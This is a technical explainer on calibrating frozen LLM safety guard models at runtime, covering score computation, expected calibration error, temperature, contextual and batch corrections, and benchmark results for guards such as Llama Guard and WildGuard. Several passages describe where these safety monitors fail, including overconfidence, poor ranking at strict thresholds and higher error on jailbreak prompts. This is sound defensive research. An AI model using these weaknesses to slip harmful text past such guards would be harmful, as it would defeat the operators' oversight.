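# Calibrating frozen LLM guard models at runtime, and what held-out data can guarantee

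## What is a guard model, and what does calibrating it without retraining mean?

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Chatbot operators use one to check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both, and their software blocks or escalates whatever the guard labels unsafe. Most guards can also produce a score, a number that rises with the likelihood that the text is unsafe. If the system blocks too much or too little, operators often leave the guard's weights unchanged and instead correct its scores or move the threshold, the score above which the system blocks text. They make either adjustment using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Both adjustments are called calibration, although they have different goals and support different guarantees.

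### Where a guard sits

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first guard of this type and separated prompt classification, which judges the user's message, from response classification, which judges the chatbot's answer. One model does both, and only the wording of its instructions changes. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which documents the later Llama Guard 4, a check on the user's message must leave out the answer, while a check on the answer must include the message for context.

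A guard placed before the main model can stop a request before the model does any work, but it has to judge the request without seeing the answer. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a guard placed after the main model can still catch harmful text when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the main model's safety training) has succeeded. Checking the answer adds delay, however. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reduces this delay by rerunning a small guard after each sentence of a streamed answer and cutting the answer off once the score reaches the threshold.

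The guard's position matters for calibration because prompts, finished answers and half-finished answers get different scores. If an operator chooses a threshold on finished answers and then applies it after every sentence, each benign answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. The guard will then block at least as many benign answers as it would if it checked only the finished answer, and usually more.

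### From two logits to a score

At each step a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a real number, larger for tokens that are more likely to come next. Llama Guard's training makes it begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and each of these is a single token. The score therefore comes from the first step of the reply. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and apply the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

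p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) shows that only the difference between the logits matters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

The difference between the two logits is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. With logits of 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the log-odds are 3 and the score is 1 / (1 + e^−3) = 0.953. Logits of 104 and 101 would give the same score. Doubling the log-odds to 6 raises the score to 0.998, an increase of less than 0.05. Correction methods usually work on log-odds because inputs with nearly equal probabilities near 0 or 1 can still have clearly different log-odds.

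Guards differ in how they compute the score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for Llama Guard's third generation, describes the score as the probability of the first token and does not mention renormalising. If "unsafe" has probability 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.20, the raw score is 0.60 and the renormalised score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The operator can use either score, provided it is the same one on the calibration set and on live traffic.

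*ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guard family, uses the tokens "Yes" and "No" and adds two adjustable constants to the formula, though the published results use values that give them no effect. ShieldGemma answers one question per type of harm, and its overall score is the highest of the resulting scores. This maximum need not be the probability of anything, even when each individual score is a probability. For example, if two independent harms each have probability 0.5, the probability that at least one is present is 0.75, but the maximum is 0.5.

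Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) score these guards by letting the reasoning finish, appending the start of the answer field, and then reading the logits for the two labels. Most scores from their fine-tuned safety classifier were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the scores for wrong verdicts.

### The threshold and the two error rates

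A guard that reports the more likely of its two labels has a threshold of 0.5, or log-odds of zero. An operator who can see the score can choose any other threshold. Each threshold produces a false positive rate, which is the share of benign inputs that the system blocks, and a miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. The table gives invented counts for 900 benign and 100 harmful inputs.

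| Threshold | Benign, blocked | Benign, let through | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 855 | 90 | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 891 | 70 | 30 | 1% | 30% |

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes just because harmful inputs become rarer. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, though either may stay the same.

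The tradeoff can be much worse in practice than in the table. At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested blocked 15.3% of benign inputs and caught 76.9% of harmful ones, averaged over safety benchmarks. With the threshold tight enough to hold false positives to 1%, it caught 13.8% of harmful inputs. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at the same false positive rate. The tight threshold missed most harmful inputs because so many benign inputs had equally extreme scores.

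### Two things called calibration

Probability calibration makes a guard's scores match the actual rate of unsafe inputs. Of all inputs with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be unsafe. Liu and colleagues state the condition in terms of confidence, which is the probability assigned to the guard's chosen label. Among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. For a guard with two labels, a score of 0.1 is a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists ten existing guards whose confidence and accuracy differ by 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points on average.

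Threshold calibration aims only to keep an error rate within a limit. The operator chooses the error rate and the limit, such as a false positive rate of at most 5%, and uses the calibration set to find a threshold that meets it. The score doesn't have to be a probability, because only the order in which it ranks the inputs matters. If a transformation preserves that order, applying it to both the scores and the threshold blocks exactly the same inputs.

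A guard can have either property without the other. Two hypothetical guards can illustrate this. Each was tested on 500 benign and 500 harmful inputs and gives every input one of only two scores.

| Guard | Score | Inputs with this score | Harmful among them | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| A | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| B | 0.99 | 470 | 450 | 96% |
| B | 0.90 | 530 | 50 | 9% |

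Guard A's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it blocks 100 of the 500 benign inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. The only way to get that rate below 5% is to block nothing. Guard B's probabilities are badly wrong. Inputs it scores at 0.90 have a 9% chance of being harmful, and at a threshold of 0.5 it blocks everything. At a threshold of 0.95, though, it has a false positive rate of 4% (20 of 500) and a miss rate of 10% (50 of 500).

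Relabelling B's scores as 0.96 and 0.09 would correct its probabilities without changing those decisions. No relabelling helps A reach the 5% limit, because its benign and harmful inputs share the same scores. The guard itself determines how inputs are ranked, and neither type of calibration can change that ranking much.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows the same limit in real guards. The audit applied safety guards to a task they had not learned, detecting whether a model was complying with a request. At their original thresholds, the guards scored very low on F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Ten labelled pairs from the new domain were enough to set thresholds that raised F1 to between 0.54 and 0.80. The guards still trailed the audit's own detector, which ranked the cases better.

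Which type an operator needs depends on what the score is for. Suppose that missing a harmful input is nine times as bad as blocking a benign one. If p is the probability that an input is harmful, blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p and letting it through has an expected loss of 9p, so blocking is better whenever p exceeds 0.1. This rule works only if the score used as p is a real probability. With guard B, it would block every input with a score of 0.90, although those inputs have a 9% chance of being harmful and letting them through is slightly better. Probability calibration also matters when sending doubtful cases to human reviewers, because it determines whether a score near 0.5 really marks a case as doubtful. *Granite Guardian* (2024), for example, picked 1,000 examples for annotation because the guard's two label probabilities were nearly equal.

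An operator who has promised to block no more than 1% of benign requests needs threshold calibration. The 4% in the example was measured on past data. We can expect it to hold for future inputs only if we assume they are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that both come from the same source.

### What "training-free" covers

Training-free calibration does not change the guard's weights. It still uses data and may involve fitting, but the operator fits only one or two numbers outside the network.

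The usual single number is a temperature T, which divides both logits and therefore the log-odds. With T = 2, log-odds of 3 become 1.5 and the score falls from 0.953 to 0.818. Liu and colleagues describe the standard method, which chooses the T that makes the correct labels on a held-out set most likely. Dividing by a positive T doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so the verdicts at the 0.5 threshold and their accuracy stay the same. A second number, added to the log-odds, moves all scores up or down together and can change verdicts.

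Threshold calibration may involve no fitting. The operator sorts the scores of, say, 1,000 held-out benign inputs and uses a quantile as the threshold. If the threshold is the eleventh-highest score and there are no ties, ten inputs, or 1% of that set, score above it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this arrangement in a guard built for deployment. Its developers trained the 0.8-billion-parameter version on 1,227,290 rows, then used held-out data to set a threshold for each label. The server loads these thresholds at runtime.

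Building a detector from a frozen model's activations is different from calibrating a guard model, because it creates a new classifier with its own scores. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), for example, builds such a detector from hidden activations and 50 labelled prompts.

Rewriting the guard's instructions also leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the logits. Inan and colleagues report that adding category descriptions and a few examples to the prompt raised Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of how well scores separate harmful from benign inputs) from 0.837 to 0.872 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. An operator who edits the instructions has to recalibrate, because the old temperature and threshold were chosen for the old scores.

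### Why operators work this way, and what access they need

Some operators can't retrain their guard model because they don't have its weights. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs as an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. Such a guard is frozen only in the sense that customers can't change it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies relying on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

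Cost is another reason to avoid retraining, and Liu and colleagues cite it as their reason for studying corrections applied after training. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters, too large to run at usable speed without a graphics processor (Llama Guard 4 is larger, with 12 billion). However, Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and found that further fine-tuning on another organisation's data worked well. For an operator who holds the weights, collecting labelled data and testing the new model from scratch may cost more than the training itself.

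The operator's traffic and policy also differ from those the developer had in mind, so a default threshold cannot suit every deployment. Guards come with different lists of forbidden content, and two companies with the same list may still disagree about what it forbids. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 on Meta's test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on how common harmful examples are.

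What an operator can do about it depends on what the guard returns:

| Task | What the guard must return | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a temperature, with or without a shift | Both label logits, or a score with enough decimals to recover the log-odds | Benign and harmful |
| Set a threshold for a false positive rate | Any score that ranks the inputs | Benign |
| Set a threshold for a miss rate | Any score that ranks the inputs | Harmful |
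| Measure the error rates as they stand | A verdict | Benign and harmful |

Liu and colleagues hold that the corrections they tested do not apply to closed models that hide their logits. This restriction is unnecessary when the scores come from a two-label softmax, because log(p / (1 − p)) recovers the difference between the logits unless the score has been rounded to exactly 0 or 1. Their objection is stronger for commercial services that don't disclose how they compute their scores. An operator can still fit a curve that maps those scores to observed frequencies, but has no reason to expect a single temperature to calibrate them.

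Coarse scores further limit the choice of threshold. When Inan and colleagues compared moderation services in 2023, Microsoft's Azure service returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, which left them six thresholds to try. A guard that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a software wrapper that runs Llama Guard 3 and returns the label and the violated categories but leaves the score field empty. The page's benchmark table gives a false positive rate of 2.8% on the XSTest prompts and 12.6% on the OR-Bench prompts. An operator whose traffic resembles OR-Bench can measure the false positive rate through this wrapper, but needs a score from the underlying model to lower it by adjusting a threshold.

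## How far are guard models' scores from true probabilities?

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a guard's scores are from true probabilities by averaging the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. In the two comparisons of guard models below, average ECEs range from about 9% to 29%. A single guard's ECE varies even more from one test set to another. A guard with a low ECE can still miss most harmful inputs at a strict threshold.

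### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, sort the guard's predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, acc_m is the bin's accuracy and conf_m is its average confidence. Liu and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1. A guard with two labels always has at least 0.5 confidence in the label it chooses, so only the top eight bins can contain predictions.

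The example below uses invented counts and five bins of width 0.2. The lowest two are empty, which leaves three.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 574 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

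The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.120, or 12%. This guard is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence (87.4%) minus its accuracy (75.4%). A guard with confidence near 1 on every input therefore has an ECE close to its error rate.

The survey also lists several alternatives. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 15 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the true label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages −log of the probability the guard gave to the correct label. It penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The loss on a benign input is 0.69 if its score is 0.5 and 4.6 if its score is 0.99.

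### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues posted the first systematic study of guard calibration in October 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. All nine judge responses, and six also judge prompts. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI) to 28.5% on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% on responses. Every guard's average was above 10%, which the study treats as poor. Corrections applied afterwards only partly reduced these errors.

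On one large set of prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidences above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. Overconfidence was common, but the paper's appendix lists MD-Judge and two guards from NVIDIA's Aegis family as not overconfident. ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident. An operator has to check this separately, because lowering the confidence of an underconfident guard makes its calibration worse.

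The averages also combine very different results. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The original Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on the OpenAI data but 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The mix of labels probably explains much of this, because a guard that readily answers "unsafe" will look well calibrated on a set where every prompt is unsafe. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain no safe prompts, while 69% of the OpenAI prompts are safe.

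Liu and colleagues then tested prompts generated by automated jailbreak methods. The ECE of the six prompt guards averaged 51% on these prompts (the paper's figure of 54% leaves out WildGuard) and 20% on the matching responses. The authors suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do.

WildGuard apparently recognised most of the jailbreak prompts but was too unsure about them. Its ECE was 34.9%, even though its F1 on the harmful class was 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same verdicts, more than 21 of the 34.9 percentage points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

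A guard's calibration also varied with the chatbot whose responses it judged. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest training data as a possible cause, since Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models. They say that guards with more varied training data generalise better, but the ECE of one such guard still ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%.

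Some of this variation is noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses. If 45 responses fall evenly into five bins, each bin holds nine. Even if the guard is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy of nine predictions with confidence 0.8 will miss 0.8 by 11 percentage points on average. Every such miss adds to ECE, so small samples inflate it. Noise can't explain all of Llama Guard's 39-point range, but differences of a few points between chatbots mean little.

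### The 2026 comparison

*Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) covers newer guards, including Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. It also introduces LLaDA-Guard, which masks parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The model uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the log-odds instead of predicting a label.

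The table gives averages over seven datasets for nine of the thirteen models. Lower is better in every column.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
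| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.21 | 0.63 |

The authors rank their own model first on all three measures, using test sets they chose. It beats Llama Guard 3 on ECE by less than one percentage point and has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE is 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. It also needs more computation, because by default it scores three masked versions of the text under each label, while an ordinary guard needs a single pass.

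Llama Guard 4 shows why ECE is not enough on its own. Its ECE is in the middle of the table, but its NLL is by far the worst. A guard that gave every input an uninformative score of 0.5 would have a better NLL, 0.69. Llama Guard 4's Brier score, however, is much better than the 0.25 such a guard would get. This is probably because Llama Guard 4 made a small number of mistakes with extreme confidence, which NLL penalizes much more than the Brier score does.

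The paper also measures overconfident errors, as the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. It plots these rates but doesn't give exact values. LLaDA-Guard has a low ECE and a low rate of overconfident errors. Qwen3Guard's rate is substantially higher, even though it ranks harmful inputs above benign ones better than any other guard in the comparison.

WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat fell from 19.8% in Liu and colleagues' study to 8.0% in the 2026 study, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 14.5% to 7.7%. The weights hadn't changed, so the lower figures must come from differences in the test procedure, such as the wording of the instructions, the selection of examples or the bins, and aren't evidence that guards have improved. Comparing ECEs from different papers is therefore a poor way to choose a guard.

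Both studies also found that some guards' response scores partly reflect the risk of the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 still gave "safe" an average probability of only 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe, compared with 62.9% when it was safe. *Safety Reconstructed* paired the same 250 safe responses with both safe and unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4.

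### Why reasoning makes scores nearly binary

Guards that reason before answering have the most extreme scores. Na compared one such guard, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, with ResponseGuard, the small guard that rechecks an answer after each sentence and gives a score without reasoning. GuardReasoner-VL gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful inputs it catches). ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%.

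The extreme scores come from the point at which the software reads them. A guard can write many different reasoning texts about the same input x. Its overall probability of "unsafe" would be an average over all of them:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r)

The software reads only the last term, for the one reasoning text r that the guard wrote. If that text concludes that a request is harmful, the guard will almost certainly label it "unsafe", even if it was unclear at the start whether the request was harmful. Training strengthens this link. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that the text-only GuardReasoner learned from reasoning that supported the correct label, and that a later training stage rewarded reasoning that led to a matching verdict.

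Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every token to read the score, and saw the scores become extreme. For one harmless prompt, the score rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. In every model shown, the average score for benign inputs that the guard wrongly flagged rose steadily towards certainty. With reasoning switched off, their fine-tuned guard gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7 and was less confident when it was wrong.

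Sampling several reasoning texts and averaging their scores, as the formula suggests, would probably help little. In Na's results, two independently sampled texts led GuardReasoner-VL to the same verdict in 97.5% of text cases, so the average would usually stay close to zero or one. Matching verdicts can still be wrong, since the guard can repeat the same mistake each time. In the text-only study, Na also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guard's internal activations. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This steady confidence, together with the rising scores that Chegini and colleagues saw, suggests that reasoning can make a guard more certain without giving it better evidence, although the two groups studied different models.

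Extreme scores are a bigger problem because they also rank inputs poorly at strict thresholds. In Na's text-only test, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, while a much smaller guard without reasoning caught 44.8%. Na built the smaller guard, and the two also differ in design. Chegini and colleagues ran better-controlled comparisons by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model they hadn't fine-tuned for safety, caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

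Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Storing more decimal places isn't enough either. When Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's log-odds, which spread out scores close to zero and one, a larger number of benign inputs still had very high values with reasoning than without it. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped somewhat, raising the share of unsafe inputs caught on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better overall without reasoning.

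### What ECE does not measure

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.85, all correct, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 84 are correct. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.92, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 leaves a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy in each half, so the ECE is 15%. Narrower bins reveal more of these cancelling errors, but they contain fewer examples, which makes the estimate noisier.

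As a check, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of general language models used as content moderators, repeated the ECE calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. The models ranked in the same order, with ECEs from 12.7% to 36.8%.

Most of the studies above bin predictions by confidence in the chosen label, which puts risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in the same bin. *ProbGuard* (2026) separates them by using ten bins of predicted risk. The difference becomes important when harmful inputs are rare.

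Consider a guard that gives every input a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and is right 90% of the time on both harmful and benign inputs. On a test set that is half harmful, its scores are perfect probabilities, and the ECE is zero by either method. Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 live inputs are harmful:

| Score | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

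The guard is still right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, so the ECE based on confidence is zero. But an input with a score of 0.9 has only an 8.3% chance of being harmful. Grouping inputs by predicted risk instead reveals this miscalibration, with an ECE of 17.6%.

If a guard makes more mistakes on one class than on the other, the share of harmful examples in the test set also changes its confidence-based ECE. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much, so its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. Its overall ECE could be almost any figure between those two, depending on the test set's mix of harmful and benign items. OLMo-2-7B flagged too little. It had the lowest overall ECE in the benchmark but the highest miss rate of the ranked models.

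ECE also weights errors by how many predictions they affect, wherever they fall in the score range. With 10,000 benign test inputs, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the 100 highest scores. Even if the guard were completely wrong about all 100, they could add at most one percentage point to its ECE.

A score with a lower ECE can still catch fewer harmful inputs at a low false positive rate. A model can state its confidence in words, or the operator can calculate it from the label probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, stated confidence had the lower ECE for every model. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B without reasoning caught 10.0% of harmful inputs with stated confidence and 30.6% with label probabilities. On five of the nine datasets, it caught none with stated confidence. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they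 state their confidence, which leaves too few distinct scores to set a precise threshold.

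## How can a frozen guard's scores be corrected at runtime?

The simplest corrections put every score through the same formula. They can bring scores closer to true probabilities, but they don't change how the guard ranks inputs, so they can't lower the miss rate at a given false positive rate. To change the ranking or overturn individual verdicts, an operator needs more information than a single score provides. That information can come from several differently worded prompts, from the guard's internal activations or from a second model.

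### Corrections that use only the score

In the formulas below, L stands for the guard's log-odds on an input and L′ for the corrected log-odds. Temperature scaling divides by a constant:

L′ = L / T

T is the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled held-out examples. Suppose a guard's log-odds are always 3 or −3, which is a confidence of 0.953, but only 80% of its verdicts are correct. The best temperature lowers its confidence to 0.8, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, so T = 3 / 1.386 = 2.16.

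Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator runs the guard once on an input without content, such as a single space, and records its log-odds, L₀. The method treats any preference for one label on this input as a bias that affects all other inputs too, and subtracts it:

L′ = L − L₀

If the guard gives the blank input a 0.10 probability of being unsafe, L₀ is log(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. Log-odds of 3 then become 5.20, and the score rises from 0.953 to 0.994. The corrected score exceeds 0.5 whenever L exceeds L₀, or equivalently, whenever the original score exceeds 0.10. Applying this correction with a threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks the same inputs as leaving the scores alone and lowering the threshold to 0.10.

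Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs taken from the target traffic. It uses their mean score, m, in place of the blank input's score:

L′ = L − log(m / (1 − m))

Liu and colleagues put a minus sign before the mean, presumably by mistake, since a negative number has no real logarithm. Without the minus sign, a corrected threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an original threshold of m.

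Platt scaling combines both kinds of change by fitting a slope a and an intercept b to labelled examples, so that L′ = aL + b. The table applies each formula to the same score, with invented constants.

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Data needed | 0.953 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | L / 2 | Labelled examples | 0.818 |
| Contextual calibration, blank input at 0.10 | L + 2.20 | One content-free input | 0.994 |
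| Batch calibration, mean score 0.40 | L + 0.41 | Unlabelled target inputs | 0.968 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.5 and b = 1 | 0.5L + 1 | Labelled examples | 0.924 |

Isotonic regression also needs labels but assumes no formula. It sorts the labelled examples by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to their labels, which are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose four examples with scores of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The labels drop between 0.70 and 0.80, so the method merges those two examples and gives both a corrected score of 0.5. The result is crude with so few examples, but with thousands, isotonic regression can correct distortions that a straight line in log-odds can't.

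Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration all keep the inputs in the same order, because L′ always rises with L, so none of them offers a better pair of error rates than moving the threshold on the original scores. Platt scaling also keeps the order, unless the fitted slope is zero or negative. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can give them the same score, and then no threshold can separate them.

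This holds for a guard with two labels and one constant for all inputs. An operator who recomputes m for every small batch is no longer using one constant. An input with log-odds of 2 in a batch with a mean score of 0.9 is corrected to −0.20, while an input with log-odds of 1 in a batch with a mean of 0.1 is corrected to 3.20. Their order changes only because of the other inputs in their batches. A guard that reports the highest of several category scores can also rank inputs differently if each category gets its own constant.

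### What the corrections did to nine guards

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the nine guards from the previous section. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble unsafe ones, and reused it on every other dataset. For contextual calibration, they used a space as the content-free input. For batch calibration, they treated each full test set as one batch. The table shows average ECE in percent.

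| Guard | Prompts, uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Responses, uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
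| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts but only two of the nine on responses. Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine on responses. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before scaling, so the fitted temperature probably lowered its confidence unnecessarily.

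The averages for prompts overstate the benefit of temperature scaling because they include XSTest, the set on which Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature. Llama Guard's ECE on that set fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Without XSTest, temperature scaling changes each guard's average by less than one percentage point and makes three of the six worse.

A temperature fitted on similar data did better. Liu and colleagues fitted one on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set, which lowered Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%. The XSTest temperature lowered it only to 26.0%. The remaining error is large, probably because most of Llama Guard's mistakes are missed harmful prompts. At its default threshold, it missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in the test set and blocked 2.4% of the benign ones. Its scores are too low, and temperature scaling only partly fixes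 that because it reduces confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike.

Contextual calibration adds a constant that raises all the scores. On the same prompts, it reduced Llama Guard's ECE to 20.9% without any labels. It also gave a lower ECE than the in-domain temperature for Llama Guard 2 (15.3% against 19.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (15.0% against 16.4%). But the constant comes from the blank input, so it stays the same on datasets where the guard already blocks too much. On HarmBench, Llama Guard 3 blocked 35.3% of the benign responses and missed only 3.7% of the harmful ones. Contextual calibration raised its scores further, and its ECE increased from 27.2% to 39.7%.

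WildGuard has the most extreme reversals. The next table compares its ECE on prompts with that of Aegis Defensive, the stricter of NVIDIA's two guards, and gives the share of harmful prompts in each dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Harmful | WildGuard, uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Aegis Defensive, uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
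| HarmBench | 100 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 30.6 | 50.5 | 58.7 | 56.2 |
| Aegis | 65 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| XSTest | 44 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 44 | 19.7 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 33.8 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| ToxicChat | 13 | 19.8 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 9.5 | 34.6 |

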